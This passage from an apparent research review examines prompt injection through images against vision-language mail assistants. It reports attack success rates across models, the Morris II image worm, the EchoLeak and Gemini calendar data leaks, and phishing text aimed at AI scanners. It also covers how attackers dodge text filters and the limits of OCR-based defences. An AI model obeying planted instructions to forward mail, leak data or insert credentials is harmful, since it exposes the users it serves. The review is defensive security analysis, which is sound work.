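Training can also make a model more selective about pictured instructions. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on pictured requests, half of which conflicted with the system prompt on small matters like the number of paragraphs. They rewarded the model for following the system prompt in those cases, then tested it on harmful requests split between a picture and typed text. With a safety prompt but no extra training, the model fully complied with 27.0% of these requests. Training with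 conflicts lowered this to 7.4%, but training on pictured requests without conflicts lowered it only to 22.6%.

These were harmful requests from users, and the safety prompt instructed the model to treat writing in images as the user's input. That instruction would be wrong for a mail assistant, because the image comes from a stranger and should have less authority than the user. A developer could use the same method with examples in which the image conflicts with the user's request, but Sansoterra and colleagues did not test that.

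### A defence for text that leaves pictures alone

Zhang and colleagues ran most of these comparisons to test a defence they call Pictionary. It turns all untrusted text into images before the model reads it, while the system prompt and the user's request remain text. An instruction typed in an email then reaches the model as an image, and the model is less likely to obey it in that form. The defence needs no retraining or extra classifier.

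Pictionary does not cover attacks that arrive as images, which the team puts outside its scope. In the newsletter, it would convert the paragraphs about races and mooring fees but leave the poster unchanged, so an instruction on the poster would succeed as often as before. For a mail assistant, the image rates in the table are therefore roughly the rates at which attacks would still succeed with the defence in place. A developer who adopts Pictionary should also run the text filter before the conversion, because afterwards the filter would have no text to read.

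The conversion raised API charges by 26% to 55% in the team's tests on programming and customer service. Models also miscopied some strings. On AgentDojo pages, their accuracy for words containing digits, email addresses or web addresses ranged from 92.5% to 100%, depending on the model. A wrong digit in a booking code or an account number would matter in mail. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered ordinary questions almost as well from page images as from text, but kept only 62% of its text score when an answer combined two separate passages.

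### Three small requests and six models

Liu and colleagues also examined whether the gap depends on what the planted instruction requests. They took 191 English sources with questions and answers, mostly research papers and reference documents, and planted the same instruction in a text version and a page-image version of each. The system prompt told the model not to trust the document. The instruction requested one of three operations:

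- *Append*: answer the question, then add a marker on a new line. This is almost exactly what the sailing club's poster requests.
- *Format*: put the marker and the answer together on one line.
- *Replace*: give a fixed phrase in place of the answer.

The table shows the ASR for each operation, with text before image.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% / 5.01% | 71.72% / 11.35% | 98.73% / 77.96% |
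| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% / 0.00% | 72.12% / 0.00% | 29.53% / 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% / 0.00% | 5.11% / 0.00% | 0.93% / 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% / 47.27% | 97.85% / 59.79% | 30.57% / 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% / 4.48% | 61.63% / 1.92% | 0.24% / 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% / 0.61% | 89.26% / 6.69% | 3.60% / 0.00% |

Models obey instructions in images less often than instructions in text in every case, but testing a single operation is a poor guide to how a model responds to others. Qwen3-VL-8B adds a marker line in only 5% of cases but replaces its whole answer in 78%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often adds the marker and almost never replaces its answer.

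The gap between obedience to typed and image instructions is also a poor measure of safety on its own. Haiku 5.5 has a small gap because it obeys almost no instructions in either form. GPT-5-nano also obeys 0% of the image instructions for append and format, but it obeys most of the typed versions.

General weakness at reading page images does not explain why Qwen3-VL-8B follows planted instructions less often in images than in text. Liu and colleagues looked at the 46 sources for which the model gave a perfect answer in both forms. It appended the marker in 72% of the text versions and 3% of the image versions.

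The low image rates did not hold in a further test on 90 of the sources, in which the team moved the instruction to its own page and changed its wording. Qwen3-VL-8B appended the exact marker in 51% to 59% of the image versions, depending on the kind of marker, compared with about 5% in the main test. This is worrying for mail, where a poster or scanned letter is usually a separate picture.

The team also let a simulated attacker try several wordings. They ranked 16 wordings for each operation on 30 sources, fixed the order, and counted the other 60 sources on which at least one of the first few wordings worked. With one wording, Qwen3-VL-8B appended the marker 37 percentage points less often when the instruction was in an image than when it was in text. With eight, the difference was 3 points, and the format operation succeeded on every source in both forms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behaved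 similarly for append and format, but replacement remained harder through images. GPT-5-nano showed a clear gap between images and text for every operation, however many wordings the attacker tried.

Eight attempts is a small number for an adaptive attacker, so for some models the modality gap protects mainly against careless attackers.

### Type size, blur and concealment

An instruction in an image works only if the model can read it. Liu and colleagues varied the type size and page-image width for the replace operation on Qwen3-VL-8B. Increasing the type size from 20 to 32, or widening the image from 704 to 1,280 pixels, raised the attack success rate by more than 25 percentage points. Larger type made less difference once the resolution was high. At the lowest resolution, the model's score on ordinary questions also dropped, from 48.7 to 42.2 out of 100. Shrinking every incoming image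 would therefore stop some attacks but also make the assistant worse at reading legitimate images, such as invoices.

The Cisco researchers who put the threshold for reliable reading at about 8 to 10 pixels also tested distorted images. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found that heavy blur reduced compliance with harmful requests from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral-Large-3 and from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tilting the page by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate on both models but made no difference to GPT-4o, which complied with about 6% of requests either way. A crooked scan may therefore prevent some assistants, but not others, from reading the text.

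Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared typed requests with requests shown in images. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed requests and at most 7.7% of those in images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 46.6% and 21.6%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B complied with nearly half in either form. In all these tests, the typed message told the model to follow the image, so the tests measured how often models refuse harmful requests, not how often they ignore a stranger's instructions.

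A model may rarely obey requests in tiny type because it cannot read them or because it reads them and refuses. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) sorted GPT-4o's failures on 50 requests in 6-pixel type that had worked as typed text. GPT-4o replied that it could not read the writing in 35 cases and refused in 10. Most of the apparent safety at that size came from the model's inability to read the text, and a model that could read smaller type would lose that protection.

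When Chen and colleagues shrank planted instructions to 8 pixels, the rate of unauthorised tool calls fell from 47% to 7% on Claude Opus 4.7 and to 5% on GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Faint type defeated the attack on the first two models but hardly changed the rate on Gemini.

Hiding the writing from people can also make the model less likely to obey it. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) put instructions into photographs to test whether GPT-4-turbo would output a given string instead of describing the scene. Brightly coloured, visible writing succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the wording. The most successful concealed version reached 64%, and the one that blended most closely into the photograph never exceeded 10%.

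GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and Nagaraja and colleagues sent each photograph without text, so the instruction didn't compete with a user's request. Their rates are probably too high for a mail assistant that has been asked for a summary. The trade-off should hold wherever faint writing is harder for the model to read, although Chen and colleagues found that some recent models read it nearly as well as bold type.

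Attackers also have less need to hide the writing in mail than in a photograph that people will look at. They have to hide it only from a recipient who opens the message. If an assistant sorts the mail overnight, they don't have to hide it at all and can use the plain, legible type that works best.

### Reading an instruction without obeying it

Some attacks fail because the model can't read the type, but many fail after it has read the instruction correctly. Liu and colleagues tested reading and obeying separately by giving three models different tasks on the same documents. The first task was to copy out the planted passage, and the second was to identify the requested operation and the exact marker. In the third, the model answered the original question, and the researchers checked whether it also carried out the instruction.

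Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied 91% of the append instructions in images and identified 91%, but obeyed only 38%. It copied 96% of the replacement instructions and identified 99%, but obeyed none. GPT-5-nano copied and identified more than half of the append and format instructions in images, but obeyed none.

The copying task has its own weakness, because a model that can read an instruction may obey it instead of copying it, and so get a low score for reading. Qwen3-VL-8B copied only 1% of the typed replacement instructions, but it obeyed the instruction in 89 of 90 cases when it should have been copying.

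Qwen3-VL-8B followed instructions in OCR transcripts of the pages far more often than instructions in the page images, which supports the same conclusion.

A user's permission can remove much of the protection. Liu and colleagues left the page unchanged and had the user either forbid or permit the operation it requested, without restating the operation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obeyed few pictured instructions when the user forbade the operation, but obeyed every instruction, typed or pictured, when the user permitted it. Qwen3-VL-8B also obeyed pictured append and format instructions much more often with permission. GPT-5-nano obeyed nearly all permitted typed instructions, but far fewer of the pictured ones.

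People often give mail assistants this sort of permission. A user who forwards a scanned form and writes "please do what this asks" has authorised whatever the form contains, including a line the user never noticed. An assistant that ignores instructions in images when it summarises may follow the same instructions when the user delegates a task.

### An instruction that spreads across the page

Liu and colleagues also investigated where Qwen3-VL-8B holds a planted instruction internally. Language models use attention, a mechanism through which each position in the input or output draws information from other positions. The researchers blocked all other positions from drawing on those that contained the instruction, then checked whether the model still followed the instruction.

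| What the researchers blocked | Append, text | Append, image | Format, text | Format, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.63% | 53.13% | 83.33% | 79.17% |
| The positions of the instruction | 0.00% | 46.88% | 0.00% | 76.04% |
| The whole page with the instruction | – | 0.00% | – | 0.00% |

Blocking the instruction's own positions stopped it completely when it was given as text, but made little difference when it was in an image. To stop it there, the researchers had to block the entire page. This is probably because the image encoder mixes information between patches, so even patches that show blank paper or an unrelated paragraph carry the instruction before the language model receives them.

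A further test supports this. The team kept the instruction's own positions blocked and replaced the encoding of the rest of the page with that of a clean page, and the model stopped obeying. When the replacement came from a page whose instruction named a different marker, the model produced that marker. The pixels outside the instruction were identical in all these pages, so the difference must have come from the encoder.

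Telling the language model to ignore the patches where an instruction was found therefore gives little protection. Painting over the writing before the encoder runs should work, as should withholding the whole picture. The experiment covers 48 documents and one open model with 8 billion parameters, but many VLMs have encoders that mix patches this way.

### What the blind spot costs

The append rates show what happens when a text filter is good at its job and cannot inspect images. Suppose a hypothetical filter stops 95% of typed injections and no pictured ones. If *T* is the ASR for typed instructions without a filter, *I* the ASR for pictured ones, and *c* the share of typed injections that the filter stops, an attacker who can choose the form succeeds at the higher of two rates:

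max((1 − *c*) × *T*, *I*)

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the filter reduces the success rate of typed injections from 93.97% to about 4.7% (0.05 × 93.97%). The rate for injections in images remains 47.27%, ten times as high, so images are now the attacker's better option. The filter has only halved the attacker's best chance of success, although its statistics show that it stops 95% of the injections it checks.

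The filter reduced the rate at which GPT-5-nano followed typed instructions from 77.95% to about 3.9%. It still misses instructions in images, but an attacker gains nothing by using them because GPT-5-nano followed none of them.

Images work better than typed text for attackers once the filter stops more than 1 − *I*/*T* of typed injections, where *I* and *T* are the success rates of image injections and unfiltered typed injections. This threshold is about 50% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so even a mediocre filter pushes attackers towards images. For Qwen3-VL-8B it is about 93%. With replacement instead of append, Qwen's threshold drops to 21%, and a filter that stops 95% of typed injections leaves success rates of 4.9% for text and 78% for images. How much the filter's blind spot matters therefore depends on the operation as well as the model.

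The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to stop an injection that would have worked and one that would have failed. It also uses fixed wordings. The 0% for GPT-5-nano comes from 191 documents, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%. When the instruction was on a separate page, the model appended the marker in about 1% of image versions. Both rates are below the 3.9% that gets through as text.

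None of these rates measures serious harm, because getting a model to add a marker line is much easier than getting it to forward private mail. The model can add the line and still answer the user's question. Attackers face another obstacle, according to Chen and colleagues, because a tool call works only if the model produces the exact function name and arguments.

A low rate does not guarantee safety, because a model that ignores one fixed request for a marker may still make a harmful tool call when an adaptive attacker has had hundreds of attempts. The need for exact details also offers only modest protection. On AgentDojo, the image ASR rose by at most 6.2 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues also counted harmful tool calls with wrong or missing details, so errors such as a miscopied account number had stopped few of the attacks.

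## What has been shown on mail assistants and seen in real mail

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an emailed picture steering a mail assistant that people actually use. The nearest laboratory study emailed a picture to an assistant that the researchers had built themselves. The published attacks on real assistants used text. Benchmarks can estimate how often a model follows instructions written in a picture, but they don't show whether anyone has used such instructions in a working attack on a mail assistant.

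### A picture that made a test assistant forward mail

In the first version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi sent their own experimental mail assistant an email with a doctored picture attached. The assistant forwarded the email to other people, although nobody had opened the attachment. Each forwarded copy would carry the picture to another inbox, so the attack could spread like a worm. The team named it Morris II, after the Morris Worm of 1988.

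The assistant was a Python program connected to LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model. For each incoming email, the program asked the model whether to forward it, reply to it or treat it as spam. It then gave the model eight recent emails from one researcher's mailbox and asked which correspondents might be interested in the new message. If the answer to the first question was "forward", the program forwarded the message without asking anyone for approval.

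The researchers ran the test on a real sales advertisement from the drone maker DJI. LLaVA classified the original as spam. When the researchers altered the picture but kept the text, LLaVA classified the email as something to forward.

The team made changes across the DJI picture, too slight for a person to notice, that pushed the model towards one particular output. The sailing club's poster instead contains a request that anyone can read and that a model may or may not obey. Because the changes to the DJI picture were not legible writing, findings about type size and the modality gap do not apply to it, and OCR software would have found no instruction in it.

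Preparing such a picture took far more knowledge than a stranger sending an email normally has. The researchers had full access to the model and knew which output made the program forward a message. They prepared the picture using the advertisement's text and nearly the same classification request that the assistant would use. They defend these assumptions by arguing that only a few models are widely used and that some are public or have leaked. They also suggest that a picture prepared on one model could work on another, but did not test this.

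In 80 runs, Cohen and colleagues measured whom the model chose as recipients. It chose correspondents from the first three of the eight emails less than 34% of the time, and those from the last five more than half the time. They give no success rate for the forwarding itself, which they treat as automatic once the picture produces the right classification. In a separate test with ten other pictures, they tried to make LLaVA output specified passages of 1 to 64 tokens, and the success rate fell as the passages grew longer.

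The experiment is dated because it used LLaVA-7B, a small research model from 2023 that could take in only 2,048 tokens, so the team had to cut each email to its first 256 tokens. The study shows that a picture can steer a mail program that acts on a model's output without approval, but its results can't be used to estimate how often this would work on a current product. The closest recent figures come from Chen and colleagues, who reached success rates of at least 47% on three leading models, but their pictures were in the user's own message.

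In the later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues define the self-copying instruction as a piece of text and assume an attacker who can only send email and knows nothing about the model. The target is an assistant that stores incoming mail and retrieves old messages when it drafts new ones. In tests on mail from the energy company Enron, the instruction spread to a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated. The researchers also built a safeguard, the Virtual Donkey, which looks for output that copies the input. It caught every worm in their main test, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. It would probably have missed the DJI picture, because that picture made the model output a classification rather than a copy of anything in the email.

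*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) qualifies the text results in two ways. The recipient does not have to click on anything, but the assistant must store, retrieve and process the message automatically. The leaked data went to other users along the chain, not back to the attacker. The review treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed on public email systems. In early 2024, Cohen and colleagues expected AI worms to appear in real products, perhaps within two or three years.

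### Text attacks on assistants in use

The EchoLeak attack worked on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, through real mail, but it used a typed instruction. A stranger's email could make Copilot leak confidential data through an outgoing image link when the user later asked an ordinary work question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

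The email got past Microsoft's existing classifier for injected instructions because it resembled a normal business request to a human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, but it was a researchers' demonstration on a live product, and their timeline records no exploitation by attackers.

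The image link carried no instruction, so the case is not evidence that Copilot follows instructions in pictures. Some of the repairs could still help against such instructions. Microsoft reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. If those options cover attachments, they would block a stranger's poster as well as typed text. Reddy and Gujral also mention that Copilot now strips embedded images from incoming outside content. They discuss this as protection against leaks and planted text, and it is unclear whether it applies to attached image files.

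In the widest test of working mail agents, Wu and colleagues attacked 63 applications that connect a language model to a live mailbox, whereas Abdelnabi and colleagues had used a simulated assistant for their contest. Wu's team found the applications on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, so the results do not carry over directly to Copilot or to Gemini in Gmail. The attacks were text emails that imitated technical notices from a mail system, making the attacker's request look like routine maintenance.

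With Gmail as the mail service, the attack eventually succeeded on every application with each of six models. The goal was to extract a private message that the researchers had made up and placed in a test mailbox. The success rate reached 100% because the researchers repeated the attack on each application until it worked. The 378 combinations of application and model took 696 attempts, so about 54% of attempts succeeded.

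The table compares these results with controlled trials on four software frameworks for building agents. Those trials also covered phishing, misleading output and damage to the mailbox, with 80 for each model.

| Model | Success in controlled trials | Average attempts to first success on real applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% | 2.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 1.92 |
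| Qwen3.5 | 78.75% | 1.57 |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.5% | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 1.41 |

The choice of model affected how much effort an attack took but not its eventual outcome. Wording mattered far more, with simple commands planted in an email succeeding in about 5% to 8% of the controlled trials, compared with 73.5% for the imitation notices. Delimiters, reminders to the model and similar measures left the success rate above 71%. A prototype that compared an email's claims about the mailbox with the mail server's records stopped all 480 controlled attacks.

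Wu and colleagues notified 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the problem. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. The team withheld the identifiers because the flaws were still unfixed when the paper appeared.

Google's assistant, Gemini, had a comparable weakness in handling calendar invitations. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), the company Miggo Security wrote text in an invitation that made Gemini copy details of a user's private meetings into a new calendar event when the user asked an innocent question about the day's schedule. In many company configurations, the attacker could read that event. The attack no longer works.

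At least two more Copilot cases have followed EchoLeak. In June, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a flaw that exposed sensitive emails and login codes. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, together called ReLeak. The summaries of both articles don't specify how the instruction reached the model, so neither case counts as an image-borne attack unless the technical details show that an image carried the instruction.

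### What attackers have sent

Some real phishing mail contains material meant for AI systems. In the campaigns that security companies have described, attackers hid it in the message's code, not in pictures.

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. More than a year later, in October 2026, the company analysed a message that carried both hidden text for AI assistants and a password-protected attachment meant for the human reader. Infosecurity Magazine also mentions an invoice email with hidden text intended to make the summary list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. Barracuda describes what such text could make an assistant do, but gives no case in which an assistant is known to have complied.

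Sublime Security, another company that sells email protection, has published actual samples. Bertiger and Wescott's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes two phishing emails from spring 2026. One contained hidden text from a sportswear newsletter, and the other a passage from a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would mistake the messages for legitimate mail. Neither passage contains an instruction, although Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection. The passages are more like the random words that spammers added to image spam twenty years ago.

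A later sample fits the term better. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) analyses a password-stealing campaign whose emails also included text imitating browser data and an AI system's own reasoning. This text was apparently meant to make a security scanner overlook the phishing link. SC Media covers another such campaign, which the security company StrongestLayer named Chameleon's Trap. Its injected text also targeted AI security tools.

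The samples from Sublime and StrongestLayer targeted the software that decides whether a message reaches the inbox, not the assistant that summarises it afterwards. An attacker who fools that software gets a phishing email delivered but gains no control over the user's mailbox. Barracuda's message more closely resembles an attack on a mail assistant.

None of these companies gives a usable figure for how common the attacks are. Bertiger and Wescott put the dramatic kind of injection at "less than 1%" but do not say what total the percentage refers to. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott reports seeing a few dozen distinct cases of hidden text in one week, none of which worked. That count cannot be converted to a rate without the number of messages Sublime scanned that week.

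Barracuda and Sublime both profit when customers worry about new kinds of malicious email, and Sublime's posts invite readers to book a demonstration. Their samples are still useful evidence that attackers are trying this. Vendors deserve somewhat more trust when they play down the threat, because doing so goes against their own interest. Bertiger and Wescott call attacks on mailbox agents mostly proof of concept and expect few until such agents are common. Darktrace's *How email-delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection so far. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project on generative AI security, told ReversingLabs that he saw signs of experimentation and of attack tools on sale in underground communities, but no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email.

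### InkJect and pictures outside mail

One vendor report does concern pictures, though in software development. On 1 July, the AI security company DeepKeep (2026) announced a weakness it calls InkJect. Its researchers placed instructions in pictures in a public code repository, and a user then asked a model to build something with that repository. In one test, the user wanted a simple information page for a website, but the model also added a member login with administrator credentials, which would have given an attacker full access.

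DeepKeep's demonstration resembles mail more closely than Trail of Bits' Gemini CLI demonstration does, because the coding model fetched the picture itself during a task, much as a mail assistant might open an attachment to answer a question.

The evidence is hard to weigh, however. DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and reports that success varied between them, but it gives no rates. Its chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, claims that models that would refuse a typed attack followed the instruction when it was in a picture. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite tendency, and in one of their benchmarks GPT-5.4 mini followed no fixed instructions in pictures. Both can be true, since an instruction may fail as text and succeed as a picture, but only paired trials would show how often that happens.

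DeepKeep also states that little more than a single academic paper had addressed this kind of attack. That claim is wrong, or at least very narrow, since Cohen and colleagues were already building on a 2023 study of instructions in images and sounds. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) follows DeepKeep's announcement almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

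### How much the lack of reports proves

Security companies found the hidden text in phishing emails because their products read the code of messages. If the attackers had put their instructions in images, a scanner that reads only text would have missed them, and its maker would have had no sample to report.

Suppose attackers send *n* messages with image-borne instructions, and each has a chance *d* that somebody notices the instruction, understands its purpose and publishes the case. If the messages are independent, the chance of no public report is

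P(no report) = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If a hundred messages were sent and each had a 5% chance (*d*) of being detected and published, the chance of seeing no reports would be about 0.6%, so having none would be strong evidence that nobody had sent that many. If *d* were only 0.1%, that chance would be about 90%, and we would expect no reports with or without the attacks. These values are illustrative, but *d* is probably low where scanners do not inspect pictures.

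A common way of finding planted text does not help with pictures either. Wilson recommends looking for text that the recipient cannot see, which is easier than judging whether a sentence is a malicious instruction. ReversingLabs describes a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint in which this would have worked well, because 472 of the 1,009 characters that a mail summariser passed to its model were invisible to the reader. The writing on the sailing club's poster is visible to everyone, so this check would find nothing suspicious.

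Published samples also come mostly from failed attacks, whatever form the instruction takes. Vendors collect the messages their products flag, so an injection that makes the scanner classify a message as harmless also keeps that message out of the collection. This may be part of the reason Wescott saw no successful cases.

A count from a company that reads the pictures in its customers' mail would be much better evidence. If the company checked a million pictures with software that recognises half of all planted instructions and found none, the true rate would probably be below about six per million. None of the vendors discussed here has published such a count.

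Image-borne attacks on mail may be rare because typed instructions still work. Most models also follow them more readily than instructions in images. When Wu and colleagues ran 120 of their attack emails through four popular spam and phishing classifiers, each classifier flagged fewer than one in ten. An attacker who can get typed instructions past the filter has little reason to use an image. That could change as text filters improve, as it did in the mid-2000s, when spammers turned to images.

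## Reading images with OCR before filtering

The most direct fix for a text filter that cannot read images is to give it the words they contain. OCR software extracts the text from every image in a message, the mail system adds it to the message's own text, and the filter scores the combined text. In the sailing club's newsletter, the filter would receive the poster's request for a closing line as text, along with the paragraphs about races and mooring fees.

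Parts of this arrangement already exist. Gmail administrators can turn on OCR for attachments, and according to Google's *Use optical character recognition to read images*, the extracted words then go through the same content rules as the rest of the message. One such rule might quarantine any message that contains a credit card number. Microsoft offers a similar scan of Exchange mail in Purview, its data-protection service. Both products look for sensitive data or banned content, so a company would still have to add a filter for injected instructions. Invariant Labs, which makes guardrails for AI agents, publishes a short code example that runs OCR on each image and raises an error if an injection detector flags the extracted words. Like the Bifrost gateway, the example checks each image without the message around it.

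### From picture to verdict

The software first normalises the image by decoding the file, turning it upright and adjusting its size and contrast. Small type can disappear if the software shrinks a large scan too far, and the software can't process a file in an unsupported format. Gmail's OCR accepts GIF files but skips pictures inside PDF and Word attachments. Microsoft's scan of Exchange mail reads pictures inside Office files and archives, but only 20 per file. It skips images larger than 20 MB, and its list of supported formats omits GIF. A defender needs to know which pictures the OCR software has skipped, because an unread picture and a picture without writing both produce an empty transcript.

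The software then looks for regions that contain text. It can miss a short line in a corner or lettering across a busy photograph, and text it misses never reaches the recognition step. It can also mistake a fence or patterned fabric for writing and add nonsense to the transcript.

Recognition turns each region into characters. Researchers commonly measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

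*S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words, and *N* the number of words on the page. OCR can miss a planted instruction and still have a low error rate. If its only error is dropping a 12-word instruction from a 600-word page, the error rate is 2%.

The OCR software then has to put the recognised pieces of text back into reading order. A poster often has columns, boxes and captions, and software that reads straight across can splice half of one sentence into another. The club's request might come out so mixed with the race dates that a text classifier no longer detects it. The assistant's model works from the picture, so it may follow the layout easily.

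The filter now classifies the message and the transcript together, so a long scan can exceed its limit. Google's *Model Armor release notes* give the injection filter a limit of 10,000 tokens, or about 40,000 characters. If the filter finds nothing malicious in a longer text, it reports that it skipped detection. An application that blocks a message only when the filter reports a detection would let such a message through. The developer can split a long text into overlapping pieces, though each piece then loses some of its context.

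Errors in the transcript also carry over into classification. *WebPII* (2026) describes this problem in software that uses OCR followed by GPT-4o-mini to find personal data in screenshots of shopping sites. On pages with little text, OCR misread footers and company names, and the model then flagged the garbled strings as sensitive. On crowded pages, the model overlooked relevant details and sometimes missed private information in gift messages. A filter for injected instructions does a different job, but OCR errors would affect it in the same way.

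Finally, the system decides what to do with the score. Google Cloud lets developers choose how confident Model Armor must be before it flags something, and warns that the most sensitive setting can produce many false alarms. It generally advises requiring more confidence at first, but accepts that the most sensitive setting may suit prompt injection, where a miss can do serious harm. In a mail assistant, false alarms do less harm if the system withholds only the flagged picture from the model and leaves the message in the inbox, where the recipient can still open it. The assistant can mention that it didn't read the picture. The same response suits pictures that the OCR software could not process.

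### When OCR and the model read different words

Even accurate OCR software may not extract the words that the assistant's model reads. Traditional OCR programs recognise characters with little regard for whether they form a sensible word, whereas a VLM has learned which words usually go together and may replace an odd word with a more likely one. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, using 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page, rendered the pages as images, and checked whether 15 systems transcribed the altered text as printed.

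On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of traditional OCR by less than 0.8 percentage points and that of general-purpose VLMs by up to 6.9. Some VLMs also turned words with scrambled letters back into the originals. Qwen3.5-4B did this for 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM specialised for reading documents, did it for 59%. Traditional OCR never did, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, which is also a VLM.

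If the club's poster contained a misprint, a traditional OCR program would pass the misprint to the filter, while the assistant's model might read the intended word. A filter that looks for exact phrases would then miss a phrase that the model read as intended. A classifier that scores the whole text should be less affected, but Lee and colleagues did not test filters.

Using a VLM for the transcription would bring the two readings closer together, but in the same tests, altered words made some VLMs misread the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered English words rose to 7.3 times its normal level, compared with at most 2.7 times for traditional OCR. Some VLMs also failed on whole pages, for example by refusing the task or repeating themselves. The two traditional programs processed all 500 English pages in every version, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each failed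 on at least one version of 9% to 10% of the pages. But when random letters replaced the originals in Korean text, the error rate of Tesseract, a widely used traditional OCR program, rose more than that of any other system.

A VLM used for OCR may also obey a planted instruction instead of transcribing it, as in the copying test by Liu and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly copied only 67% to 76% of the planted passages in page images, depending on the operation, though some of the failures may be small copying errors rather than obeyed instructions. Defenders should therefore test a VLM used for OCR on pages with planted instructions as well as on clean documents.

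The size of an image can change which words a system reads. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial vision-language models on 300 new images, each containing two overlapping texts. People could read both texts at full size. Most of the models read one almost as well as people did, but almost never extracted all of the other. When the images were reduced from 512 to 64 pixels on a side, the models could read only the text they had missed before.

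An OCR program and an assistant that work at different sizes could therefore extract different words from the same picture, even if both read it correctly. The remedy for resizing, checking the same pixels that go to the model, also applies here. Running OCR on the original as well requires a second scan but covers text that is legible at only one of the two sizes.

Some pictures convey an instruction without any writing, so OCR would return an empty transcript. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes models that worked out a programming command from a series of simple pictures, in one case a command to delete a file. It gives no success rates, and its examples involve code, not mail. An attacker who wants an assistant to forward a message also has to convey an exact address, which is hard to do without writing. For mail, wordless pictures are probably a smaller problem than text that OCR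 misses or garbles, but only a guard model that looks at the image itself has a chance of detecting them.

*MPIDetector* (2026) claims that standard OCR-based defences often fail on noisy images or raise huge numbers of false alarms. The paper promotes a competing method in which a language model reasons directly about the image. Its criticism is plausible for photographs and poor scans, but much of the text in business mail is clean type on a plain background, which suits OCR.

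### The text filter's own errors

Even a perfect transcript cannot make the text filter better than it is on typed text. If *r* is the chance that OCR recovers enough of a planted instruction for the filter to judge it, and *f* is the chance that the filter then flags it, the two together catch a share of

*D* = *r* × *f*

Microsoft's classifier caught 60% to 68% of the working attacks in the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest. If OCR recovers 95% of the instructions in images and the text filter catches 65% of those, the system detects about 62% overall. Perfect OCR would raise that only to 65%, while a filter that caught 90% would raise it to about 86% with the same OCR, so once the OCR is reasonably good, money is better spent on the filter.

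This calculation leaves out another benefit of OCR. Once the filter receives the transcript, an attacker who uses a picture must again choose, as the contestants did, between wording that works on the model and wording that escapes the filter.

The extra text from OCR can also cause more false alarms, because posters, forms and screenshots often contain legitimate instructions, such as "send this page to the office by Friday". A defender can estimate the increase by running the filter on a sample of ordinary mail with and without the OCR text and comparing how many messages it flags.

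### Whether the model should receive the transcript

The OCR transcript made for the filter can also be given to the assistant's model in place of the image. Text takes less compute to process than a large image, and the replacement removes anything in the picture that OCR cannot read. But it also turns a pictured instruction into a typed one, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, models tended to follow typed instructions over pictured ones.

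Liu and colleagues measured the effect of OCR on Qwen3-VL-8B with 89 of their documents, using the append and format instructions. The model followed 1.11% of the instructions when given the page images and 70.96% when given the original text. With OCR transcripts, it followed 41.80% despite the recognition errors.

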